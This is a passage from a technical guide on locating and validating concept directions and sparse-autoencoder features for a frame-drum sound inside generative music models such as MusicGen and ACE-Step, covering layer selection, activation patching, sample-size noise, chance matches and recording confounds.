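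To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. Five clips are too few for this test, but the musician can count drum strokes instead. If the clips contain 40 strokes, and the top feature is active on 24 of them and the next on 14 of the other 16, the musician probably needs both features to locate the drum.

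Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to every word starting with "s" except "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its vector included some of the "starts with s" direction. They reproduced the effect in a toy dataset where one property occurred only together with a more common one. The SAE learned one feature for the common property that switched off whenever the rarer one was present, and a second feature that represented both. This reconstructs the data just as well, with one active feature instead of two.

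In music, the common property could be percussion and the rarer one the frame drum. A general percussion feature might then be inactive on the five clips, even though they contain only percussion, and the frame-drum feature would also represent percussion in general. If its percussion and frame-drum parts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the feature and the frame-drum part is only 0.71. A feature active on four of the five clips is also worth checking, because a more specific feature may have replaced it on the fifth.

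Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. These SAEs were all for text models, but absorption is caused by the pressure to use few features, so there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't also occur in SAEs for audio models.

In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) found that one musical concept can be spread over many features. They studied MuQ and MusicFM, two networks that represent music without generating it, where "major chord" corresponded to a ring of twelve features, one for each root note. They found such rings by training SAEs on versions of the same songs shifted by a semitone. The musician can similarly shift the drum clips up a semitone and see which leading features stay active. Features for the instrument mostly should, while features for the drum's tuning should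 not.

A sound may also have no matching feature. In the same study, linear probes could weakly detect when the current chord was the tonic (the home chord of the key), but even the SAE features closest to those probes could not. Lin and Xia suggest that the networks may not represent the tonic as a separate concept and that the probe detects it by combining information about chords. Alternatively, the SAE may drop weak signals.

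The dictionary's settings can also be the reason no feature matches. In MusicGen's layer 12, the smaller dictionary had no features that passed Singh and colleagues' filter at k = 32, but 109 at k = 100. Some features are much less sensitive to such choices. Three separately trained dictionaries at layer 36 all had a feature for distorted rock. If no feature matches the frame drum, it makes sense to try a second dictionary before concluding anything about the model. The musician can use the drum direction instead of a feature if it still separates new recordings well.

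## Which layers and moments should be searched?

Every search so far has started from the activations at one layer, pooled over some part of a clip. The large MusicGen has 48 layers and produces 50 frames a second, so a ten-second drum clip has 24,000 residual-stream vectors. A diffusion model has a different set of activations at each noise level. The musician can choose a layer by how well a probe detects the drum there in held-out clips, or by how much the layer affects the generated sound. These two methods often lead to different layers.

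### Choosing by held-out accuracy

Zhao and colleagues ranked all 48 layers of the large MusicGen by probe accuracy. They used Wei and colleagues' synthetic clips, with 70 percent for training, 15 percent for choosing settings and 15 percent for testing. At each layer they fitted a probe to the activations, averaged over the clip, and calculated how its output would change if each activation rose slightly. If gᵢ is this gradient for clip i, the matrix

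M = (1/n) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

shows which directions the probe is most sensitive to. They stretched the activations along those directions, refitted the probe and repeated this 15 times. The most sensitive direction became the layer's concept direction, and the probe's AUC on the validation clips determined the layer's rank. For notes, layer 37 came first.

They then steered only the top-ranked layers and used their own probes to check whether the output contained the target. They used CLAP to measure how well the output still matched its text prompt.

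| Layers steered | Target recognised | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 40% | 0.31 |
| Top 8 | 68% | 0.29 |
| Top 12 | 88% | 0.26 |
| Top 16 | 94% | 0.23 |
| Top 24 | 97% | 0.16 |
| All 48 | 96% | 0.16 |

The 24 lowest-ranked layers added nothing, so the ranking seems useful. But there was no comparison with 16 random layers, and steering fewer layers is a weaker intervention, which may by itself explain some of the better match with the prompt.

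Koo and colleagues searched at a finer scale, testing individual attention heads. Each layer of the same model has 32 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers per frame. They trained 1,536 logistic regressions for every instrument, one per head. They used multitrack recordings to create mixes with and without the instrument. Removing silence left 8.3 hours of paired data for drums, 8.0 for bass, 13.1 for guitar and 5.7 for piano. The best head was right 85.1 percent of the time, averaged over the four instruments. Drums and bass were easier to recognise than guitar and piano, and accuracy varied considerably between heads in the same layer.

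The best place to look also depended on the concept. Only a few heads could be used to identify the key of a piece. Most heads in the early layers, particularly layer 7, predicted emotion fairly well, but the best head for emotion was in layer 27. In RAVE, the best depth depends on whether one reads a whole layer or a single neuron.

With only ten pairs of examples, or one minute of audio, the best head still averaged 79.1 percent. However, Koo and colleagues identified that head using a separate set of test recordings, which a musician with only five clips would not have. If the musician trains on three drum clips and tests on the other two, along with ten comparison recordings, a useless head has a 1 in 66 chance of ranking both drum clips above all the comparison recordings. About 23 of the 1,536 heads would do this by luck, compared with fewer than one of the 48 layers.

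It therefore seems better to choose among layers than among heads, using a larger set of related recordings. A few hundred passages with and without drums would be enough to rank the layers, and the musician could save the five clips for finding the direction. This assumes that the model represents the frame drum in roughly the same layers as other drums.

### Choosing by effect on the output

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* uses activation patching to measure how much each cross-attention layer contributes to a concept. The impact of layer l on concept c is

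I(l, c) = [s(c in layer l only) − s(c in no layer)] / [s(c in every layer) − s(c in no layer)],

where s is the similarity between the generated audio and the name of the concept. Layers that don't receive the prompt for c receive a counterfactual prompt instead. For example, suppose the audio scores 0.20 for "violin" when every layer receives "trumpet", 0.40 when every layer receives "violin", and 0.30 when only layer 8 does. Layer 8 then has an impact of 0.5.

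The prompts are captions from a collection called MusicCaps, with only the words for the concept changed: "violin" becomes "trumpet", and "reggae" becomes "metal". The study used up to 256 such pairs per concept and eight random seeds per prompt, which makes up to 2,048 generations for each layer it tested. The concepts were six instruments, three genres, tempo, mood and the singer's gender. These layers had an average impact of at least 0.10:

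| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers above the threshold (impact) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | 24 | 7 (0.29), 8 (0.49) |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 12 (0.22), 13 (0.51), 14 (0.12) |
| AudioLDM2 | 64 | 45 (0.33), 46 (0.15), 51 (0.36) |

(The paper gives the AudioLDM2 site as layers 45 to 51, but only three of those seven reach its threshold.)

The same few layers had most of the influence over instruments, genres, tempo, mood and vocals, so they are a reasonable place to start searching for other sounds. The layer numbers may not apply to newer models such as ACE-Step 1.5 and Stable Audio 3.

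The search needs less data than the full study used. Random subsets of 34 prompt pairs per concept always gave the same two ACE-Step layers, and even subsets of four pairs usually came close. Searching with 34 pairs takes about 33 hours on one data-centre GPU for ten concepts. A single concept would take a tenth of that time, but its result would be noisier, because the results above rely on averaging scores across concepts.

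Patching one layer at a time can miss a sound that appears only when several layers receive the right prompt together, because each layer will score low on its own.

Recording the attention weights without changing them takes less compute, but it reveals less. *AIBA* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns AudioLDM2's cross-attention into maps over time and frequency, and reports that the maps overlap well with the instruments' frequency bands. But its stated settings average the attention over all the words in the prompt. Those weights add up to 1 at every point, so the average should be the same everywhere, and it isn't clear what the overlap reflects. *AIBA* also reports that Stable Audio Open has no cross-attention to record, whereas *TADA!* patches 24 cross-attention layers in it, so it's worth checking a model's code before planning a search.

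### Patching MusicGen

Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues, in *Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models*, patched all three kinds of block in MusicGen (self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward), which gives 72 sites in the 24-layer small model. They ran 100 prompts for one concept, such as guitar, and 100 for another, such as piano. Then they generated the guitar music again while replacing one block's output with its average over the piano prompts. In a second version, they instead added the difference in means (the block's piano average minus its guitar average) to its output. They used an audio classifier to measure how the odds of each label changed.

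Patching the feed-forward blocks moved the output from guitar towards piano. Replacing the attention outputs mostly had the opposite effect. A second version of the attention replacement helped, but much less than patching the feed-forward blocks. Patching was most effective at the final layer and least effective at the first, perhaps because later layers can undo an early change.

These rankings are less useful for adding a frame drum. Most of the effect came from removing the original sound and much less from introducing the new one, so a patch can score well just by damaging the guitar.

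The weak results for attention also seem to conflict with *TADA!*, where cross-attention layers had strong effects. The models come from different families, and the patches also differ. *TADA!* replaces only the information a layer takes from the text, so the layer can still respond to the audio in progress. The patch that gave weak results substitutes an average over 100 other pieces, which overwrites that response.

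Vélez Vásquez and colleagues also tried the DecoderLens, which turns a middle layer's output into audio as if it came from the last layer. Instruments were about equally recognisable up to layer 19 and became clearer in the last few layers. The earlier layers could still contain information about instruments, because their outputs differ so much from the last layer's that EnCodec may be unable to decode them, and many of the intermediate results were distorted. Probes avoid this problem because a separate one is trained on each layer.

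### Why the readable layers may not be the effective ones

*TADA!* allows a fairly direct comparison in ACE-Step between where a concept is readable and where steering works. AUSteer, the sign-counting method mentioned earlier, selects activations by how readable the concept is in them, which is not the same as held-out accuracy. For piano, 59 percent of the activations it selected were in layer 22 and only 2.4 percent were in layers 7 and 8. Yet steering towards piano worked about twice as well in layers 7 and 8 alone as with AUSteer's selection. For acoustic versus electric guitar, AUSteer's selection mostly matched these two layers, with 64 percent of its activations in them.

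All cross-attention layers receive the prompt, so the word "piano" can consistently affect layer 22's activations even if earlier layers have already determined the instrumentation. Similarly, whatever layer 8 adds to the residual stream usually remains there, so a probe can detect it in later layers that do nothing further with it. A layer where a probe can't detect the concept can still matter if it supplies something that later layers need to combine with other information, as in the object-counting network described earlier.

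Yu, Ma and Xia (2026), in *Music Circuit*, found a related split in YuE2, a song generator with 28 layers. YuE2 writes a score as text, predicts music tokens, and then renders them as audio. During the score stage, most of the neurons that contributed strongly to a style's direction were from the middle of the network upwards, and the last layer alone accounted for roughly one in four. But pushing a layer's output along that direction had the largest effect in roughly layers 3 to 12. After layer 20, pushing any single block undid less than a tenth of the style prompt's effect on the model's predictions.

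This appears to contradict the MusicGen result, in which the last layer was the most effective. The difference may arise because replacing a block's entire output in the last layer directly overwrites what the model is about to predict, whereas a small shift along one direction needs later layers to amplify it. The most effective layer therefore depends on the intervention, so the musician should test layers with the same kind of change they plan to make. If the goal is only to recognise the drum in recordings, held-out accuracy is the right criterion and patching is unnecessary.

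### Patching with clips instead of prompts

All of these patching results depend on text. The musician could prompt the model with "frame drum" and "piano" to find where the words take effect. Because so many concepts share the same layers, that would probably be close to the right place. But this method won't work for a sound that the model can't generate from a prompt. The patching in *TADA!* also covers only the layers that receive text, not the self-attention and feed-forward blocks, which process the audio itself.

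The audio pairs suggested earlier, with and without the drum mixed in, could replace the prompts. The musician would run both versions with empty text and, in a diffusion model, the same random noise. They would then rerun the version without the drum, copying in one block's output from the run with the drum. The impact formula still applies, except that s is the output's CLAP similarity to the five drum clips instead of to a word.

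In a diffusion transformer, copying the whole residual stream at one layer would tell the musician nothing. The rest of that pass depends only on the stream and on inputs that both versions share, so it would reproduce the version with the drum, and every layer would appear equally important. The patch has to be narrower, such as the output of one block or only the part of the stream along the drum direction v. If v has length 1, the patched vector is

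h′ = h + (v · h_drum − v · h) v.

In MusicGen, the recordings could serve as openings of a few seconds, and the score would depend on how the model continues them. A useful first check is whether openings with the drum lead to more drum in the continuation. If they don't, the denominator of the formula is close to zero and the scores are meaningless.

This procedure is an untested adaptation, but it would need little compute. Ten pairs with four seeds each, for two blocks in each of 24 layers, would take about 2,000 generations, or roughly an hour at the speed reported for ACE-Step.

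### Does the direction stay the same through a clip?

Even within one layer, a concept can have different directions at different moments. Yu and colleagues generated songs in five styles (pop, metal, funk, blues and country) from the same lyrics. They used 54 sets of lyrics to find directions and 15 to test them. They subtracted the average activations of the five versions from each version's activations, which removes most of what the songs share.

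A classifier trained and tested at the same position identified the style better than chance in 79 of 80 tests. But one trained at the start of the score was right 21.5 percent of the time when tested 256 tokens later, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. The direction at the start was almost perpendicular to the later ones, and the neurons that contributed most to it had little overlap with those at other positions. Only the directions at 128 and 256 tokens were clearly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.57.

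For the music tokens, by contrast, the directions from token 32 to token 256 had cosines of 0.61 to 0.74 with one another, though the start was again unlike the rest. This result is probably the better guide to MusicGen, which also predicts audio tokens. In a written score, one token may set the key and another a note's length, so it's less surprising that the same style affects them in different ways.

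These cosines indicate how much a direction averaged over a clip would lose. If n moments have directions of equal length, and any two of them have cosine c, the cosine between each direction and their average is

√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n].

When c = 0.05, as in much of the score, the average of four moments has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with each of them, so it matches none of them well. When c = 0.7, as in the music tokens, the similarity is 0.88. An average over a MusicGen clip may therefore be acceptable if it leaves out the first frames.

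Yu and colleagues reduced the problem in the score by giving more weight to positions where the style tag (the text that names the style) changes the model's prediction. They ran the same score with and without the tag and compared the probabilities for the next token at each position p. The KL divergence KLₚ is 0 if the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The weighted direction is

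δ = Σ KLₚ Δaₚ / Σ KLₚ,

where Δaₚ is the change in activations that the tag causes at position p. On average, 5 percent of the positions had 59 percent of the total weight. At most positions, then, the style hardly affects what comes next.

CLAP recognised the target style in 133 of 150 songs when the weighted direction was added to selected neurons and attention heads. It recognised the style in 90 songs with an equally weighted average, and in 73 with the direction from the start of the score. However, the equal average covered only the first 128 tokens, and nearly half of its weight was on formatting in the score's header. Some of the improvement may therefore come from including better positions, regardless of their weights.

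Averaging over music tokens didn't help control the singer's gender. The direction from the first token produced the requested gender in 38 of 64 cases, compared with 34 for an average over the first 128 tokens and 32 with no intervention. These differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that one pooling rule suits every concept.

A musician working with MusicGen could compute separate drum directions for the frames just before a stroke, during its attack and during its decay. The frames before the stroke matter because the model predicts it there. If the three directions have low cosine similarity to each other, the cause could be a real change over time or just the small number of clips. The musician can check by computing the attack direction twice, from different clips. If those two also have low similarity, the clips are too few to show a change over time.

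The KL weights could also be adapted to clips. The musician would run the same passage through the model twice, once after a few seconds of the drum and once after a comparison recording, then give more weight to the frames where the predictions differ. Like the patching procedure, this would need testing.

### Stages and noise levels

In models that work in stages, the choice of stage matters too. Yu and colleagues switched the style tag on and off in each stage of YuE2 and found that 76 percent of the tag's effect came from the score, 23 percent from the music tokens and almost none from the final rendering. The score doesn't specify instruments, so a drum's timbre must depend on the later stages. When they kept the score fixed, the singer's gender depended almost entirely on the music tokens. The coarse audio codes in ACE-Step 1.5's plan may act like YuE2's music tokens, so searching only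 the network that renders the audio could miss the concept.

There is much less evidence about which denoising pass to search in a diffusion model. *TADA!* computes a separate direction for each of ACE-Step's 30 passes but doesn't report how similar they are. Its impact scores can't identify the important passes either, since each patch stays in place throughout generation. The earlier finding that pitch settles before brightness in DiffRhythm suggests different properties depend on different passes, but it doesn't show when a drum's timbre settles.

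The musician could answer this by patching only some of the passes, for example the first, middle or last ten of 30, and comparing the impact scores. Without such a test, the safest approach is to keep a separate direction for each noise level and use each one only at the level it came from. If the directions have high cosine similarity with one another, a single average is enough.

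## How much does the result change with the choice of clips?

If the musician recorded the same frame drum five more times and repeated the search with the new clips, they would get a somewhat different direction and a different list of features, even with the same model, layer and comparison set. A short calculation can estimate the size of the difference.

### How noisy is a direction from five clips?

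In the simple model used earlier, a clip's vector is a baseline, plus what the drum adds, plus everything else about the clip. Let D be the length of the drum's shift, d the number of entries in the vector, and s² the variance of "everything else" in each entry. Averaging n clips divides that variance by n, so the difference in means is the true shift plus a random error with a squared length of about d s²/n. A large comparison set adds almost no error of its own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the two lengths combine as in Pythagoras's theorem:

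cosine with the true direction ≈ D / √(D² + d s²/n).

The table uses d = 2,048 (the large MusicGen), s = 1 and D = 10.

| Clips | Cosine with true direction | Cosine between two separate sets | Length of the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 46.3 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 22.6 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 14.2 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 10.2 |

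With five clips, most of the direction is noise, and two people who each record the drum five times get directions with a cosine of only 0.20. Using m comparison recordings adds d s²/m to the error, so a comparison set of 20 lowers the cosine for five clips from 0.44 to 0.40.

The result depends heavily on D, which is how far the drum shifts the activations. If D is 3 instead of 10, five clips give a cosine of 0.15, and it takes about 550 clips to reach 0.84. A contrast with other frame drums probably has a much smaller D than a contrast with pianos, so more specific directions need more clips.

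A noisy direction can still detect the drum accurately in new recordings, so high accuracy doesn't show that the direction is precise. With D = 10 and five clips, new recordings with and without the drum differ by 4.4 standard deviations along the estimated direction, which is enough to label about 99 percent of them correctly. The noise is a bigger problem for steering, because each step along this direction moves the activations about twice as far in irrelevant directions as towards the drum.

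The last column of the table may explain an odd finding about language models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that with more contrasting examples, the raw difference between the two sets shrank but steering improved. Directions from small sets also worked best at low strengths, while larger sets allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent. In the simple model, a difference in means from five clips is more than twice as long as the true shift, and all of the excess is noise. A large difference between five drum clips and the comparison set is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the drum strongly.

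Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the effect of sample size using 36 sets of paired examples, each for one behaviour, such as answers that do and don't express a given personality trait. For each set, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs and compared it with directions from random subsets, 25 of each size. For most behaviours, the cosine with the reference direction passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. If the formula above holds for them, a behaviour that reaches exactly 0.9 with 100 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.4 with five. So D = 10 doesn't seem too pessimistic, at least compared with language models.

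A behaviour's direction stabilised with fewer examples when the differences within its pairs pointed the same way. These behaviours were also easier to steer.

No published study seems to have measured how a direction in a generative audio model changes with the number of clips. In the closest test, described earlier, Koo and colleagues trained on ten pairs instead of hours of audio, and the best attention head's accuracy fell by only six percentage points. The small drop is encouraging for recognising an instrument, but the test doesn't show whether ten other pairs would have given a similar direction.

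### Correlated activations and regularisation

The calculation assumed that the entries vary independently, but in real activations they don't. If a loud recording raises hundreds of entries together, the noise is concentrated in a few directions. The formula still holds on average with the total variance of all entries in place of d s², but the result varies more from one set of clips to another. The error is also more likely to resemble something musical. A direction computed from five clips that happen to be loud will point partly towards loudness, and someone who listens to its top-ranked recordings may mistake that for a finding.

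Noise is easier to remove, however, when it is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose ten directions, estimated from a few thousand general recordings, account for half the total variance. Removing them from every vector before averaging raises the cosine for five clips from 0.44 to 0.57, as much as doubling the number of clips would. This only works if the drum's shift lies mostly outside those ten directions. If the drum mainly makes recordings louder or brighter, removing them would also remove part of the target.

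Regularisation, which penalises large weights in a classifier, also reduces the noise. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that stronger penalties made CAVs vary less in a small network that predicts income from census data. But a heavily penalised classifier approaches the difference in means, so we shouldn't expect it to do much better than the results in the table above. A strong penalty can also give nearly the same wrong direction every time.

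### The comparison set is only half of the problem

Wenkmann and Garreau mainly studied how much a CAV changes when only the comparison set changes. They kept the concept examples fixed, drew random comparison sets of 10 to 300 examples, and computed 50 CAVs at each size. They did this for models of images, tables, text, and images with text. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, so doubling the comparison set halves this part of the variance.

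The method made a large difference too. For one layer of an image network, the curves they fitted to the results imply the following total variances:

| Method | 10 comparison examples | 300 comparison examples |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The support vector machine improved the least, perhaps because its training is itself random. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference in means, with as many comparison examples as possible, for anyone who needs a stable direction.

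Directions can agree closely with each other and still be far from the true direction. Suppose two people use the same five drum clips but different comparison sets of 300 recordings. In the example with D = 10, their directions have a cosine of 0.99 with each other but only 0.44 with the true direction. They agree because they come from the same five clips and share those clips' accidental features. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of concept examples instead, and larger sets again gave steadier directions for all four kinds of data. They add that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

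Enlarging the comparison set may not reduce the noise in scores that count how often something crosses a threshold. Kim and colleagues' original test, for example, counts the share of images for which moving along the CAV raises a class score. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, this share stayed about equally noisy however large the comparison set was, because the effect on a few images was close to zero and kept changing sign. Averaging the results from several comparison sets reduced the noise. The share of drum clips on which a neuron fires could have the same problem, so it's worth also recording how strongly the neuron responds.

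### Ten excerpts of one recording are not ten clips

Cutting each of the five recordings into ten excerpts gives 50 files, but not the precision of 50 clips. The excerpts of a recording share its room, microphone, tuning and player, and averaging them doesn't cancel what they share. If a fraction ρ of the variance is common to a whole recording, k excerpts are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent clips. With ρ = 0.8, ten excerpts are worth 1.2 clips, and no number of excerpts can be worth more than 1.25. The 50 files are then equivalent to about six clips, so the cosine is 0.48 instead of the 0.84 that the table gives for 50. The same applies to pitch-shifted copies of a clip, and to several noise draws for one clip in a diffusion model. They reduce the noise that the processing adds, but they contain no new information about the drum.

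Using several excerpts of the same recording can also inflate test scores. If nine excerpts of a recording help to build a direction and the tenth tests it, the score may be high only because the direction reflects the sound of the room. All excerpts of a recording should therefore be on the same side of any split between building and testing.

McCallum and Grierson drew their four-second test excerpts from as many different source files as they could. But whether two recordings count as independent depends on what they are meant to be examples of. All 486 tracks in their vocal collection are by one singer, so they vary in pitch and tempo but provide only one example of a human voice. Likewise, five recordings of the musician's drum in five rooms are five examples of that drum but only one example of a frame drum.

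### Chance matches among thousands of features

A direction is a single estimate, but a search through an SAE tests every feature in its dictionary, which means 65,536 features for the largest MusicGen dictionaries. Suppose that each feature fires on a fixed share of all recordings, regardless of whether they contain the drum. This table gives the expected number that fire on every concept clip by chance:

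| Share of recordings on which each feature fires | 3 clips | 5 clips | 8 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,192 | 2,048 | 256 |
| 25% | 1,024 | 64 | 1 |
| 10% | 66 | 0.7 | 0.0007 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.000007 | almost 0 |

For example, if 65,536 features each fired on 25 percent of recordings, 64 would be expected to fire on all five clips by chance (65,536 × 0.25⁵ = 64). Nearly all chance matches come from features that fire often, so a feature that fires on all five drum clips is much stronger evidence if it rarely fires on other recordings. The filter that Singh and colleagues applied left only 412 features in one of these dictionaries at layer 24. Even if each of those fired on 25 percent of recordings, the expected number of chance matches would be 0.4. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the filter's upper limit. The lower limit hardly reduces chance matches, and it could discard a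 frame-drum feature.

The comparison set helps in the same way. If features that fire on 25 percent of recordings must also stay silent on all 20 comparison recordings, the expected number that pass falls from 64 to 0.2. But this rule would also reject a real drum feature that fires on a single tambourine in the comparison set.

The figures in the table also apply only if the clips are independent. If all five are excerpts of one recording, a feature that fires on one of them will probably fire on the rest, and the number of matching 25-percent features could approach 16,000.

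A significance test also has to account for the number of features. Spanio and Rodà tested directions for five tastes and used Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter because running more tests makes a false positive more likely. With 65,536 features, the simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 65,536, giving about 1 in 1.3 million. With five drum clips, a test based on ranks or shuffled labels can't reach this threshold unless there are at least 41 comparison recordings, because with fewer recordings there are under 1.3 million ways to choose which five get the drum label.

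### Why the winner's score is too high

The top-ranked feature owes its position partly to chance. Suppose that none of the 65,536 features is related to the drum and that their activations are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. A feature's average over five clips then has a standard deviation of 0.45. The highest of the 65,536 averages will be about 1.9, which would look like a strong response if the musician had tested only that feature. Its expected average on five new clips is zero. Real SAE features are usually zero and occasionally large, so the highest average can stand out even more by chance.

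A real drum feature's score is also inflated if it ranked first partly by chance, so the musician needs new clips to measure how well it works. A few are enough, because the first search has already shortened the list. If ten shortlisted features each fire on 10 percent of recordings, the expected number that fire on all three new drum clips by chance is 0.01.

Choosing between methods has the same effect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) warn that someone who tries probes on many SAEs and keeps the one with the best test score can easily conclude that SAEs help when they don't. To avoid this, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, then measured its accuracy on separate test data.

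Their main experiment, on 113 yes-or-no tasks in a language model, is relevant to small sets of clips because its training sets ranged from 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding SAE probes to a selection of ordinary ones brought no average improvement at any size. SAE features could plausibly have helped when data was scarce, since a probe that uses a few meaningful features has less room to fit noise than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

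This suggests that an SAE doesn't make up for having few clips. If the musician only wants to recognise the drum, an ordinary probe or a difference in means is simpler. SAE features may still be useful because the musician also wants to find and perhaps change something inside the model.

### Would another autoencoder have the same feature?

A feature that passes the test on new clips may still be specific to one dictionary, because SAE training starts from random weights and a different seed can produce a different set of features.

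Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the input weights and the output vectors. For SAEs with about 32,000 features on a small model, 42 percent of the features were shared, compared with 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 features on a much larger model. Across nine versions of the smaller SAE, about 35 percent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

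Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap, and the top-k rule gave less stable features than the older sparsity penalty. This could be a concern for MusicGen's large top-k dictionaries. Features without a counterpart also tended to fire rarely, as a frame-drum feature would. They could still be meaningful, though. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

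The results for audio are more mixed. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on HuBERT and Whisper, two models that process speech but don't generate audio. It matched features that fired on the same inputs, rather than features with similar vectors. In HuBERT, the share of features with a match under another seed was 7 percent at layer 1, 29 percent at layer 4, 48 percent at layer 7, 70 percent at layer 10 and 51 percent at layer 12. The paper's summary figure of over 50 percent therefore applies only to the late layers. Because the matching methods differ, these percentages can't show whether audio features are more stable than language features.

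For MusicGen, the only evidence is individual examples. Besides the distorted-rock feature mentioned earlier, Singh and colleagues found a string-orchestra feature in two separate dictionaries at layer 2. They chose these as the clearest cases, so we can't tell from them how common such agreement is.

Features that change between training runs can still reflect a subspace that reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the language model's predictions. Unstable features each contributed little, but together they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs, and each run divided these subspaces up differently. For example, one dictionary might describe a plane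 with two perpendicular features, and another might use the same two features rotated by 45 degrees. No feature in the first would have a cosine above 0.71 with any in the second, though both pairs describe the same plane.

A musician with two dictionaries for the same layer should therefore compare groups of features as well as single features. For example, they can take the five leading drum features in each dictionary, multiply each feature's vector uⱼ by its difference in activation Δⱼ, and add up the results. If the two sums point in similar directions, the dictionaries represent the drum similarly, even if no single feature matches. If only one SAE is available, the difference-in-means direction is a useful reference because it doesn't depend on a seed.

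### A procedure for checking the result

The musician can save the activations once and reuse them for most of these checks, so the checks need little extra computing. It's best to choose the layer, pooling rule and score beforehand, using other drum recordings if possible.

1. **Leave one recording out.** Build the direction or the feature list from four drum recordings, then score the fifth alongside 100 comparison recordings that played no part in the search. Repeat this for each of the five. If the direction had nothing to do with the drum, a left-out clip would have a 5 in 101 chance of ranking among the top five.
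2. **Resample the recordings.** Draw five recordings from the five at random, allowing repeats, and rebuild the list a few hundred times. A feature that stays in the top ten almost every time doesn't depend on a single clip. This is a coarse check, because a draw contains only 3.4 different recordings on average.
3. **Shuffle the labels.** Pool the drum and comparison recordings, give the drum label to five at random, and repeat the entire search, including any choice of layer. Save only the best score from each of 1,000 shuffles. If 30 of them equal or beat the real best score, the p-value is about 0.03.
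4. **Change the comparison set.** Repeat the search with several separate sets of similar recordings. If the results differ a lot, the sets are too small. The final direction can use all of them together.
5. **Test on new recordings.** Make at least three new recordings of the drum, preferably on different days and in different rooms, and test only the shortlisted features or the final direction. If the musician then changes the list because of the results, the next test needs new recordings again.

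In the first check, the score of the left-out clip matters more than the similarity between the five directions. Any two of those directions share three of their four clips, so they have a cosine of about 0.75 even if the clips have nothing in common. Similarly, each clip's difference from the comparison average should be compared with a direction built from the other four clips, because if the clip helps to build the direction, the cosine is about 0.45 by chance.

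The shuffling check uses the best score from each search because that accounts for the number of features, even when many are near-duplicates. McCallum and Grierson instead used a separate threshold for each neuron. If 5 percent of unrelated neurons pass such a threshold, about 500 of RAVE's roughly 10,000 neurons will pass by chance. That error rate is acceptable for estimating how widely a model tracks pitch, but not for picking out one neuron. With either method, a low p-value shows only that the five clips share something, which may be the room instead of the drum. More clips from the same room won't fix that.

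With ten or more independent recordings, the musician can also estimate how precise the direction is by splitting the recordings into two halves, giving each half its own comparison set, and computing the cosine r between the two directions. Each half's direction has a cosine of about √r with the direction that an unlimited number of similar clips would give. If two halves of five clips each give r = 0.2, each half's direction has a cosine of about 0.45 with that direction, and the direction from all ten clips has a cosine of about 0.58. The musician can then decide whether to record more clips before trying to steer with the direction.

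## When do the clips point to something other than the intended sound?

More recordings reduce random error, but they don't help with anything that all the drum clips share, such as a room. In the simple model used earlier, let a be the drum's shift and r the room's. If a share p₊ of the drum clips and a share p₋ of the comparison recordings come from that room, the difference in means approaches

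v = a + (p₊ − p₋) r

as the number of clips grows. Suppose the two shifts are perpendicular and equally long. If all the drum clips and none of the comparison recordings come from the room, the cosine between v and a can't exceed 0.71. If half the comparison recordings come from the room too, the limit rises to 0.89, and if they all do, the room cancels. The remedy for a confound is therefore usually in the comparison set.

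### What five clips can share besides the drum

The table lists nine likely confounds. A good drum direction should give low scores to the clips in the last column. If one kind of clip in that column scores about as high as the drum clips, the direction probably tracks the property they share.

| Shared property | How it enters the activations | Comparison clip that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
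| Room | Reverberation changes every frame in which a stroke decays | Another instrument in the same room |
| Microphone | It boosts and cuts the same frequencies in every clip, much as a change of timbre would | Another instrument through the same microphone |
| Loudness | It raises or lowers many activations together | Other sounds at the same peak level |
| Tempo | Regular strokes make the next one predictable | The same pattern on a woodblock |
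| Pitch range | The drum's tuning affects activations that track pitch | A bass playing the same note |
| Silence before the hit | The jump from silence to sound marks an attack | A door knock after an equally long silence |
| Genre | Activations for the style rise throughout the clip | The same genre without a frame drum |
| Accompanying instruments | Each instrument adds its own shift | The same ensemble without the drum |
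| File compression | It removes high frequencies and blurs attacks | Other recordings saved in the same format |

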